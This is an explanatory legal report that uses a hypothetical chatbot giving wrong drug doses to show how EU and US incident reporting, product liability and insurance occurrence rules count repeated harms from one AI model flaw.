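The AI Act has a separate category for harm that crosses borders, which it calls a "widespread infringement". This is an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms their collective interests, or is likely to, in either of two situations:

- It affects people in at least two EU countries other than the one where it began, where the provider is located or, if the deployer is responsible, where the deployer is established.
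- The same operator commits infringements with common features in at least three EU countries at the same time.

The draft guidance gives public health as an example of a collective interest. Under the guidance, Article 73 requires a report of a widespread infringement only if the infringement qualifies as a serious incident.

Suppose the drug-dose developer is based in Ireland and its chatbot has injured patients in France and Spain. The first situation could apply, but only if the developer had broken EU law, which a wrong answer from its chatbot does not necessarily do. The developer might have broken the law by, for instance, keeping the chatbot in service without correcting a danger that the law required it to correct.

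In the second situation, the infringements must occur "concurrently", which the draft interprets as simultaneously. The injuries need not fall on the same day if the unlawful practice is offering the chatbot in three countries throughout the spring. Because this category describes what the company did or failed to do, it fits a lasting flaw better than the definition of a serious incident does.

It shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two but does not set how many reports the developer must file, so 13 injuries could still require 13 reports, each due within two days.

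### The grouping option for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Commission's form for these reports dates from 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the form and the rules behind it by the law firm act legal, providers may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

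The separate draft form for high-risk systems does not clearly provide this option. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) lets a provider mark its report as an initial report, a follow-up or a final report, among other choices. A follow-up could update the authority on one incident, but the label alone doesn't establish that a provider may use a follow-up to add new victims.

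Suppose the drug-dose developer's model had systemic risk and the developer learned of one injury on 20 April, another on 22 April and a third on 2 May. A single report by 5 May could cover all three. If the second patient had died, though, the 10-day limit for deaths would end on 2 May, and the developer would be safer reporting by that earlier deadline.

A grouped report can still show how many people were hurt. Providers must describe the harm and the victims or affected group, and include any connected patterns they find while monitoring the model, such as totals for near misses. The developer could therefore list three injuries and add that its logs contained about 500 wrong doses.

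Providers then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It is less clear whether an injury discovered in June could go into one of these updates or would need its own report. If every later injury could go into an update, one incident might stay open until the flaw was fixed.

In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI had already told EU regulators about the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). The two companies' answers will be hard to compare unless they count episodes like the break-in in the same way.

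### Is the guidance final, and does Article 73 apply yet?

The European Commission opened its draft guidance and reporting form for high-risk systems to public comment on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The AI Act had required final guidance by 2 August that year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Act was amended in July 2026, reports that the final version had still not appeared. The Commission could add a rule for grouping repeated failures before finalizing the guidance.

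The starting date is less straightforward because the amendment does not list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones, but does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

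It therefore seems that Article 73 has formally been in force since August 2026 but that no systems are legally classified as high-risk yet. Providers probably won't have to report under it before December 2027.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply to that system only if the company later changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A flaw in an older system could therefore keep injuring people after 2027 without creating a duty to report under Article 73. These delays do not affect the duty for general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

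### Summary reports for medical devices

If the drug-dose chatbot were legally a medical device, the AI Act would require reports only of fundamental-rights violations. The developer would report the injuries under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has an explicit way to combine them.

Article 87(9) of that regulation lets a manufacturer send periodic summaries instead of individual reports of similar serious incidents involving the same device or type of device. One of these conditions must also apply:

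- The manufacturer has identified the root cause.
- It has taken corrective action in the field, such as a recall.
- The incidents are common and well documented.

Before sending summaries, the manufacturer must agree their format, content and frequency with the authority that coordinates the case.

Under the third condition, similar, familiar incidents can share a summary even if nobody knows their cause. DORA's rule might not combine such incidents. The device rule can be more flexible because the authority already knows about the problem and has agreed to receive the details in another form.

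In the example, the developer would report the first injuries individually. After its engineers traced the wrong dose to the faulty web page, the authority might accept a monthly table of further cases. Each patient could still have a row with the date and the harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is stricter about injuries. Since 2018, its Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program has let manufacturers of eligible devices combine certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. These malfunctions have not caused a death or serious injury but would be likely to if they happened again. Manufacturers must still report each death or serious injury individually.

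Each summary covers malfunctions of the same type in the same brand and model, and gives the number of events. This mostly groups failures by symptom, whatever their cause.

Suppose the chatbot were an eligible device, all 13 injuries were serious, and the developer found every wrong answer in its logs in the same quarter. The developer would have to file 13 individual injury reports, but one summary might cover the other 658 wrong answers. But manufacturers have to report new kinds of malfunction individually at first, because the summaries are meant for problems that the FDA already understands.

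### How the FDA's earlier summaries hid failures

Merging reports can mislead the public even when the regulator has the full numbers. For about two decades, an earlier FDA programme, Alternative Summary Reporting, let some manufacturers send periodic lists of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The lists did not go into MAUDE, the public database that doctors and researchers search for device failures.

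In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that manufacturers had sent reports of at least 1.1 million incidents to this separate collection since 2016. In 2016, for example, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. A surgeon who relied on MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

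The FDA argued that the programme let staff review familiar problems efficiently and spend more time on new ones. This was a reasonable aim, because an analyst may learn very little from reading thousands of nearly identical reports. But surgeons deciding whether to use a stapler needed to know how often it failed, even if the type of failure was familiar.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents. Many were malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the total is not a count of injured patients. The newer malfunction summaries do appear in MAUDE with their event counts. One entry can cover hundreds of failures, so counting entries instead of adding up their event counts still gives too low a total.

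### California and New York

California's SB 53 has no rule for adding up repeated failures, and New York's RAISE Act does not appear to have one either. But SB 53 does define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through "a single incident" involving certain dangerous behaviour by an advanced model, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The law does not explain how to tell a single incident from several.

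Suppose a criminal uses one gap in a model's safeguards to make AI agents attack hospital computers without supervision. Over three months, the attacks seriously injure one patient at each of 60 hospitals. If the attacks count as one incident, the harm exceeds the threshold of 50 people, but no single attack comes close to it. If they count separately, the developer might still have to report any that met another part of the definition, such as a loss of control that injured somebody.

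A clearer rule would make no difference to the drug-dose chatbot, which would probably fall outside the law even if it had injured 5,000 people.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it, in anonymised and aggregated form. This protects confidential information, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether five incidents in the summary came from five flaws or from one.

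### What merging saves and what it can hide

Merging reports is most justified when separate reports would obscure the pattern. If six national authorities each heard about a couple of overdoses, they might blame the patients for misunderstanding the advice. A single report describing the same wrong dose in six countries would be much harder to dismiss. It would also save the developer from writing 13 nearly identical accounts and the authorities from reading them.

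The main risk, as with the public databases, is that a count of reports hides how many people were hurt. A merged report can also delay news of later victims if the company waits for its next monthly or quarterly update. The delay may be acceptable for a harmless malfunction, but a sudden rise in injuries could mean that an attempted fix has failed.

The rules also give companies conflicting incentives when they decide whether failures share a cause. Under DORA, a firm that links several minor failures may have to file a report it would not otherwise owe. Under the device rules or the grouping option for general-purpose models, linking serious failures can reduce the number of reports. A company subject to both kinds of rule might therefore be less willing to identify a common cause under DORA than under the others.

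Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report how many people were harmed, even when they merge their reports. The developer would then gain little by arguing that its 13 injuries were one incident, and the authority could still investigate them together. The FDA had such numbers for surgical staplers but kept them out of the database that surgeons could search.

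## When does product law call the flaw itself a defect?

Product liability law determines when the maker of a product must compensate people the product injures. Courts can mostly avoid counting the incidents a flaw has caused, because the law separates the defect in the product from the damage to each person. If a court found the drug-dose chatbot defective, there would be one defect and about 13 possible claims, one for each injured patient.

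The roughly 658 users who got a wrong dose and were not harmed used the same defective product, but they would usually have no claim for compensation.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined them in section 2 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law.

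| Kind | Test | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | The weights become corrupted on one server |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | The developer leaves out a cheap check on doses |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | A pharmacy's app does not tell patients to confirm doses |

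A flaw in shared weights looks most like a design defect, because every copy of the model has it. But if the model gave a patient the wrong dose, the patient's lawyer could argue that the flaw is a manufacturing defect. On this argument, the developer intended a model that gives correct doses and training produced something else, much as a factory might contaminate a whole batch of medicine.

The label matters because a patient who claims a design defect usually has to show that a safer design existed, while a patient who proves a manufacturing defect does not.

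A model flaw seems to fit the label of design defect better than manufacturing defect, because training went as planned. Developers intend their models to work, but the makers of badly designed products intend that too. Faults in serving software can be closer to manufacturing defects. In August 2025, for example, a misconfiguration made some of Anthropic's servers run Claude in a way nobody had intended, while others ran it correctly.

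### Pacemakers that had not failed

European law has gone furthest towards treating a risk as a defect in itself. In 2005 a company now part of the US device maker Boston Scientific told doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers might gradually degrade and drain the battery early. It recommended that they consider replacing the devices, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). Early failure was 17 to 20 times as likely as normal, according to a health insurer's expert evidence reported by EU Law Radar.

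Some of the company's defibrillators, which shock a heart back into rhythm, had a problem with a magnetic switch. Hunton, a law firm, says the company advised doctors to deactivate the switch, which limited what the device could do but did not affect its monitoring.

German patients had devices of both kinds replaced, and their insurers sued for the cost without proving that each removed device was faulty. The insurers largely won in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), which decided joined cases C-503/13 and C-504/13. The court reasoned as follows:

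1. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect.
2. Patients who depend on these implants are particularly vulnerable, so they are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety.
3. The lack of safety comes from the devices' "abnormal potential for damage".
4. If devices in one group or production series have a potential defect, a court may therefore classify all of them as defective, without proof about the individual device.

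The court also decided that the cost of replacement surgery counts as damage from personal injury if the operation is necessary to restore the expected level of safety. It found that surgery was necessary for the pacemakers. For the defibrillators, it left the German court to decide whether deactivating the switch was enough.

In *Don't skip a beat*, Sanchez-Graells objects that manufacturers may pass the cost on to patients, some of whom could no longer afford a device. He also criticises the court for relying on the manufacturer's recommendation and giving too little weight to the doctors' judgement. A company that recommends surgery is more likely to have to pay for it, so it has some reason to recommend it less often.

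Lawyers disagreed about how broadly the ruling applied. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining medical devices with a raised risk of early failure, but asked whether national courts would apply it more widely. Global Compliance News' *European Court of Justice defect and recoverable damages implications for manufacturers* suggests that the reasoning could extend to many other products, such as safety equipment.

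### Does the ruling fit identical copies of a model?

The court had to reason from the series to the individual pacemaker because some of the seals might have lasted. This step is easy with a model because every exact copy of the weights has the same flaw, so proving the flaw in one copy proves it in all of them.

Showing that the risk is abnormal is harder. The pacemakers could be compared with ordinary pacemakers, but a chatbot could be compared with several things. A wrong dose in 1 of every 100 answers about a drug looks terrible compared with a printed leaflet, while a wrong dose in one of every 200,000 conversations may look ordinary compared with other chatbots. Even if rival models make the same mistake, the public may be entitled to expect better from all of them.

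Two products can also differ even when they use identical weights. A court could reasonably find the pharmacy's app defective and the travel agency's assistant safe, because the assistant's prompt rules out medical questions. So the closest equivalent to a production series is probably the model together with its prompt and filters.

The ruling on damage applies less well to a hosted model, because a developer can replace the model without touching the user, while replacing a pacemaker requires an operation. Someone who never received a wrong dose would have suffered no comparable injury, even if every copy of the chatbot were defective. A patient who took a wrong dose and then paid for tests to check for harm would have a better argument, though it is unclear whether the tests alone would count as damage.

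### Software is a product, but information is not

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, No. 2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive that the court applied to the pacemakers. It counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals, or introductory paragraphs, mention AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

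Recital 30 builds on the pacemaker ruling. It says courts should be able to find a product defective without proof that the particular item is flawed, if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". The recital discusses this for especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so it is unclear whether it applies to a general chatbot.

The injured patients face another difficulty because information is not a product under Recital 13, and the developer could argue that a wrong dose is just wrong information. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the Court of Justice ruled that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

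A chatbot differs from a newspaper because software generates its answers. According to Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". A patient could therefore argue that the defect is in the model that produced the dose, and that the dose is only a result of that defect. This seems the better argument, but it would test how courts separate software from its content.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination on their own. The bank customers who received the wrong overdraft fee would have to claim under another law, although the chatbot's flaw might be very similar to one that causes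 harm the directive covers.

Several companies may be liable for one defect. If the pharmacy's app injured a patient, the patient could claim against the pharmacy as maker of the app and against the developer as maker of a defective component. If the component were instead free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, the pharmacy would still be liable under Recital 15, but the software's maker would not.

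### Proving a defect inside a model

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The drug-dose patients may be able to show the link fairly easily if they saved the conversation, but explaining why the model gave the wrong answer would be much harder.

Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. If a defect, a causal link or both would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume them once the claimant shows they are likely. Under Recital 48, claimants should not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to benefit from this second presumption.

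The developer can challenge any of these presumptions. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the new prompt on 1 May would not settle the case. A disclaimer would not necessarily protect the developer either, because according to recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

### The maker's responsibility continues after release

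Under Article 7, a court considers when the product entered the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when it left that control. Control includes being able to supply software updates. For a hosted chatbot, the manufacturer's control could extend the relevant period from release on 1 March to withdrawal on 1 July.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product entered the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A bank that introduced a dangerous flaw in a later update could not defend itself by showing that the first version was safe.

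Another defence applies if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge available, including knowledge that became available while the manufacturer kept control. The drug-dose developer could not rely on this defence just because it didn't know about the flaw until 20 April. The defence looks weak because asking about 300 questions on the drug would probably have exposed the flaw. The developer could reply that nobody can run 300 tests on every possible subject.

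It is less clear how long a developer controls weights that others have downloaded, because the developer cannot make them install a correction. Recital 51 says manufacturers should not be liable for missing security updates if installation is beyond their control, for example because the owner ignores an update. It does not directly settle what happens when a developer publishes an entirely new set of weights.

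### Latent injuries and latent flaws

The directive sets three time limits:

| Limit | When it starts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit for starting a case | When the person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable | 3 years |
| Final limit | When the product entered the market or service | 10 years |
| Final limit if an injury was slow to appear | When the product entered the market or service | 25 years |

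Suppose the chatbot entered the market on 1 March 2027 and stayed in use. If a dose caused liver damage that took 12 years to produce symptoms, the patient might be able to sue until 2052. But if the flaw injured nobody until April 2037, the first person injured would be too late, even if they sued the next day, because the longer limit applies only when the injury itself is latent.

A "substantial modification" starts a new ten-year period. Product safety rules may define when a change is substantial. If they do not, a change is substantial under the directive if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new, different or greater hazard. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might qualify. The prompt change on 1 May probably would not, since it was meant only to reduce a risk.

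Continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification. Under recital 40, the modified product then counts as entering the market when the change actually happens. That date may be hard to establish if the model changes gradually.

### When the European rules start

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed to "after 8 December". The Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea published the correction on 7 May as *Corrección de errores de la Directiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026). Without it, a product released on 9 December could have been covered by neither the old directive nor the new one.

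Older products generally remain under the old rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Two users of the same chatbot could therefore have different rights, depending on whether they were injured before or after a major update.

EU countries must write the directive into national law, and many were late. In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. They found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

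Germany's parliament has since passed a new product liability law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, had announced the vote for 8 October, and the law passed that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

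A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

National laws implementing the directive may also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have also proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make it easier for patients to use the rule. It is doubtful whether the directive allows this change.

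### US law looks to the time of sale

Under Section 2 of the American Restatement, whether a product is defective depends on its condition "at the time of sale or distribution". This works well for a ladder, because the maker usually has no contact with it after the sale. But a hosted chatbot may change many times after a customer subscribes, so a court would have to decide whether each update, or even each conversation, was a new distribution.

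The drug-dose flaw was there from the first day, so patients in that case would not have this problem. Someone injured by a flaw in a later update might, but they could argue that the update was itself a defective product or that the company had been negligent. The Restatement also recognises a duty to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That duty could apply to the drug-dose developer from 20 April, although not every state accepts it.

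US courts also disagree about products whose defect has not yet shown. The product has not injured the owners, so they usually claim that they paid too much or that their property has lost value.

In *Khan v. Shiley* (1990), a California appeals court heard the case of a woman whose artificial heart valve was still working but was of a type that could fracture. The court rejected her defect claims because the valve had not malfunctioned, but allowed her to pursue a fraud claim. This outcome is nearly the opposite of the European pacemaker ruling.

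Federal appeals courts have disagreed on whether car owners can sue over a flaw that has not caused a malfunction. In *Briehl v. General Motors* (1999), the Eighth Circuit dismissed a case about anti-lock brakes because the owners' brakes had not malfunctioned. In *Cole v. General Motors* (2007), the Fifth Circuit accepted that owners could have suffered a financial loss from airbags that might go off unexpectedly, even though theirs had not. It still refused to let them sue as a nationwide group, because state laws differed too much.

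A subscriber who never asked the chatbot about the drug would probably lose under *Briehl*. Under *Cole*, the subscriber could argue that every copy had the flaw and was worth less than its price. But the subscriber might have difficulty showing how much less a general chatbot is worth because it gets one drug wrong.

### Vehicle recalls count the defect separately

Under US law, a safety defect can lead to a recall before it injures anyone. When a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, within five working days. Its report describes the defect and gives the number of vehicles that may have it and the estimated percentage that do. Waymo's school bus recall, for instance, was one recall of 3,067 vehicles.

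Crashes are recorded separately from the defect. A manufacturer includes relevant crash reports in its account of how it found the defect, and companies that operate automated vehicles must also report certain crashes individually. The number of cars in a recall therefore doesn't depend on the number of crashes. A recall can cover a million cars even if the defect has caused no crashes.

A similar record for the drug-dose chatbot might look like this:

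| Entry | Vehicle recall | Drug-dose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | One faulty part or program | One wrong dose |
| Population | Vehicles that may have it | Every product that uses the model |
| Share with the defect | Perhaps 5% | 100% of exact copies |
| How often it shows | Not always known | 671 times in 244 million conversations |
| Harm | Separate reports of crashes | About 13 injuries |

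The estimated share of vehicles with the defect is useful because only some cars may have the faulty part. Copies of a model with identical weights all have the same flaw, so the share will always be 100%, and the record also needs to include how often the flaw shows up.

The government can establish a vehicle defect without knowing its cause. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court accepted a "significant number of failures" as evidence. The court judged significance partly by how many parts had failed and how serious the consequences were. The same test would suit a language model better than one that required engineers to find the fault in its weights.

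### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

Unlike the EU, the US has no general rule that software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

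The ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The decision is therefore limited evidence of how other courts will rule on similar claims.

The distinction would be difficult to apply to the drug-dose chatbot, because the same failure can be described as a defect in the app (a missing dose filter) or as a problem with its content (the wrong dose). An older case, *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), favours the developer. In it, a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had become seriously ill after relying on it. A patient would argue that the chatbot, unlike a book, calculates a new reply for each user.

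### Every model makes mistakes

The main objection to calling the flaw a defect is that every language model is sometimes wrong. If one bad answer made a model defective, every model would be defective, and the word "defective" would no longer separate safe products from unsafe ones.

The objection that some flaws are unavoidable has little force for manufacturing defects. A bottling plant cannot prevent every cracked bottle, but it is still liable if one explodes and injures a customer. A low failure rate means fewer claims, but it does not excuse the failures that occur. If courts treated flaws in a model's weights as manufacturing defects, developers would in effect insure their users against the errors those flaws cause.

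For design defects, some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The developer could argue that consumers expect chatbots to make mistakes. A Georgia court accepted a similar point in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case about false statements from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. But expecting an occasional mistake is different from expecting ten times the safe dose of a medicine. The EU test also depends less on what people are used to, because it is based on the safety they are entitled to expect.

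Other courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. This test does not require a perfect model. If the new prompt had been in place from 1 March, expected injuries before May would have fallen from about 12 to 1, at almost no cost.

But the prompt might have had other drawbacks. About 61,000 conversations in those two months concerned the drug, and the chatbot gave the right dose in all but 610 of them. An instruction to refer everyone to a pharmacist would have withheld about 60,000 correct answers, some of which may have prevented mistakes. A filter that blocked only the dangerous figure would have let those answers through, but the developer could not have written it without knowing about the flaw.

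Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. The developer could not easily have foreseen a wrong dose of this particular drug, but it could certainly have foreseen that its chatbot would get some doses wrong. If the court describes the risk that broadly, the reasonable alternative is a check on all doses, and leaving it out looks much more like a defect.

California allows a patient to use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a patient shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Elsewhere the patient often has to show that a better design was available. A developer could therefore win in one state and lose in another over the same wrong answer from the same model.

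## How do insurers and courts count losses from one cause?

Under product liability law, a court can compensate each injured patient without deciding how many incidents there were. The developer's insurer often has to count them, because liability policies usually pay per "occurrence". For each occurrence, the policyholder pays the first part of the loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

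Suppose each of the 13 patients in the drug-dose example wins $1 million. For each occurrence, the developer's policy has a $500,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, with no overall cap. The insurer subtracts the deductible from the loss before applying the limit. If the injuries count as one occurrence, $12.5 million remains after the deductible, and the insurer pays the $5 million limit. If they count as 13, it pays $500,000 for each, or $6.5 million in total.

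| Award to each patient | Insurer pays for 1 occurrence | Insurer pays for 13 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $4.7 million | Nothing |
| $1 million | $5 million | $6.5 million |
| $3 million | $5 million | $32.5 million |

The developer would want one occurrence if the awards were small and 13 if they were large, and the insurer would want the opposite. The policy would pay the same under either count if each award were about $885,000. The payout also depends on the order in which the policy applies the deductible and the limit. If the policy subtracted the deductible from the limit instead, it would pay $4.5 million for a single occurrence with awards of $1 million each.

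### Cause, effect, and closeness in time and place

Standard American liability policies define an occurrence as an accident, including prolonged or repeated exposure to much the same harmful conditions. This definition can be read in many ways, and courts have developed three main tests for counting occurrences.

| Test | What the court looks at | Drug-dose occurrences | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
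| Cause | What produced the injuries | Probably 1 | $5 million |
| Effect | The separate injuries | 13 | $6.5 million |
| Time and place | Whether the injuries were close enough together to seem like one event | Probably 13 | $6.5 million |

Most states that have considered the question use the cause test, but the result depends on how far back in the chain of causes a court looks. Claims Journal (2005) describes an argument that all the asbestos claims against a company were one occurrence, because they came from its decision to make products containing asbestos. By the same argument, the 13 injuries could count as one occurrence, because they came from the drug-dose developer's decision to release its model.

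IRMI's *Variations on a Theme* discusses *Nicor* (2006), in which the Illinois Supreme Court counted a separate occurrence for each loss that resulted from "a separate and intervening human act". Each patient decided to follow the chatbot's advice, so a lawyer could cite *Nicor* to argue for 13 occurrences even under the cause test. The argument seems fairly weak, because the acts in *Nicor* were mercury spills by gas workers in different homes, not decisions by the people harmed.

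A court could also count a number of occurrences between one and 13. Suppose ten patients fell ill before the developer learned of the problem on 20 April and three fell ill afterwards. The court might treat the release and the slow response as separate causes, and so count two occurrences. The insurer would then pay $5 million for the first ten patients and $2.5 million for the other three. The total of $7.5 million is more than it would pay for either one occurrence or 13.

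Illinois courts use the time-and-place test only when an ongoing omission caused the injuries, according to Krauss (2016). The test is whether an average person would see the injuries as a single event. Proskauer describes the leading case, *Addison v. Fay* (2009), in which two boys died in an excavation pit that the owner had allegedly failed to secure. Nobody could establish how far apart they had died, and the court counted two occurrences. The drug-dose patients fell ill in different places over four months, so their injuries would be even harder to count as one occurrence.

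New York courts use a related test, the "unfortunate-event" test. They identify the incident that made the policyholder liable, then consider how closely such incidents were connected in time and place. K&L Gates' *New York Court Rejects Insurers Defenses to Coverage for Asbestos Claims* (2017) reports on claims over fireproofing sprayed on the original World Trade Center. The insurer argued that the claims were all one occurrence and that it had already paid its $10 million limit, but the court disagreed.

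### "Event" and "originating cause" in English law

English courts pay close attention to the words a policy uses to group losses. In *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (1996), a group of insurers at Lloyd's of London had sold a policy with a limit for losses from "one originating cause". Their own reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, grouped losses "arising out of one event". The lower courts had treated the two phrases as equivalent, but the House of Lords overruled them.

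Mondaq's *Aggregation in reinsurance* quotes Lord Mustill's explanation of the difference between an event and a cause. An event happens at a definite time and place and in a definite way. A cause is less restricted and can be "a continuing state of affairs" or "the absence of something happening".

A flaw in a model's weights is a continuing state of affairs, and a missing check on doses is the absence of something happening. Either could be an originating cause that makes the 13 injuries one loss. Neither is easy to describe as an event, although the developer might argue that the release on 1 March was one. A misconfiguration introduced on a known day, as at Anthropic in August 2025, would be easier to describe as an event.

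The wider phrase still has limits. In an earlier case that the House of Lords reviewed, three underwriters made the same kind of mistake in judging risks. The judge counted three originating causes because each man acted on his own misunderstanding. By that reasoning, a rival chatbot that learned the wrong dose from the same web page would have its own originating cause, unless the court treated the page itself as the originating cause.

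In a 2022 case, the Court of Appeal looked far back in the chain of events for a common cause of the claims about Ian Paterson, a surgeon who had harmed hundreds of patients over 14 years. Some had received incomplete mastectomies and others unnecessary operations. According to JD Supra, the first judge had treated these as two groups, which would have let the hospital company, Spire, recover up to £20 million. The Court of Appeal combined them, which limited Spire to £10 million. *Spire Healthcare Ltd v Royal and Sun Alliance Insurance Ltd* (MacKenzie, 2022) lists Paterson himself, his dishonesty and his disregard for patients' welfare among the factors that could unite the claims.

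This suggests that two symptoms of one flaw could count as a single loss. If a faulty web page made a chatbot give wrong doses of two drugs, an insurer could point to the page, or to the developer's failure to check its training data, as the common cause. Devereux Chambers' *Aggregation of insurance claims* describes a case in which a lack of proper staff training linked many claims.

### What makes claims "related"?

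Other policies require more than a shared cause. The UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017) concerned solicitors who handled money for 214 people investing in holiday resorts in Turkey and Morocco. The solicitors allegedly released the money to the developers without adequate security, and the projects collapsed. The claims totaled more than £10 million, but the insurer's limit was £3 million per claim.

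The policy combined claims from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". By then everyone accepted that the solicitors' mistakes were similar, but the parties disputed whether the transactions were related. The court decided that related transactions had to "fit together" in some way.

The investors in the Turkish resort met this test because they were financing the same project and were beneficiaries of the same trust. The investors in the Moroccan resort met it for the same reason. On the facts before the court, the two groups could not be combined because they had different sites and different trusts, however similar the schemes were. On those facts, two limits of £3 million would apply, though the court allowed the parties to argue further about the facts.

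The drug-dose patients' claims would probably fail this test. The patients received similar bad advice, but their conversations had no common purpose and did not depend on each other. The insurer would have a better argument under another part of the same clause, which combines claims from "one act or omission". It could argue that releasing the flawed model was that act.

The court also said that judges should not lean towards a broad or a narrow reading of these clauses, because combining claims sometimes helps the insurer and sometimes the policyholder.

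### One attack, two answers

The insurance on the World Trade Center shows how much policy wording can matter. Silverstein Properties had leased the site weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and arranged about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence. The loss was far larger, so Silverstein and the others with an interest in the buildings could claim up to $7 billion if the two planes counted as two occurrences.

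Most of the World Trade Center's insurers had not issued final policies before the attack, so the courts had to work out which draft wording each had accepted. Silverstein's broker had circulated a form that combined all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the crashes of two hijacked planes, 16 minutes apart and under one plan, were clearly a single occurrence under that definition. Travelers' form did not define "occurrence", and the court left the number of occurrences under that form to a jury.

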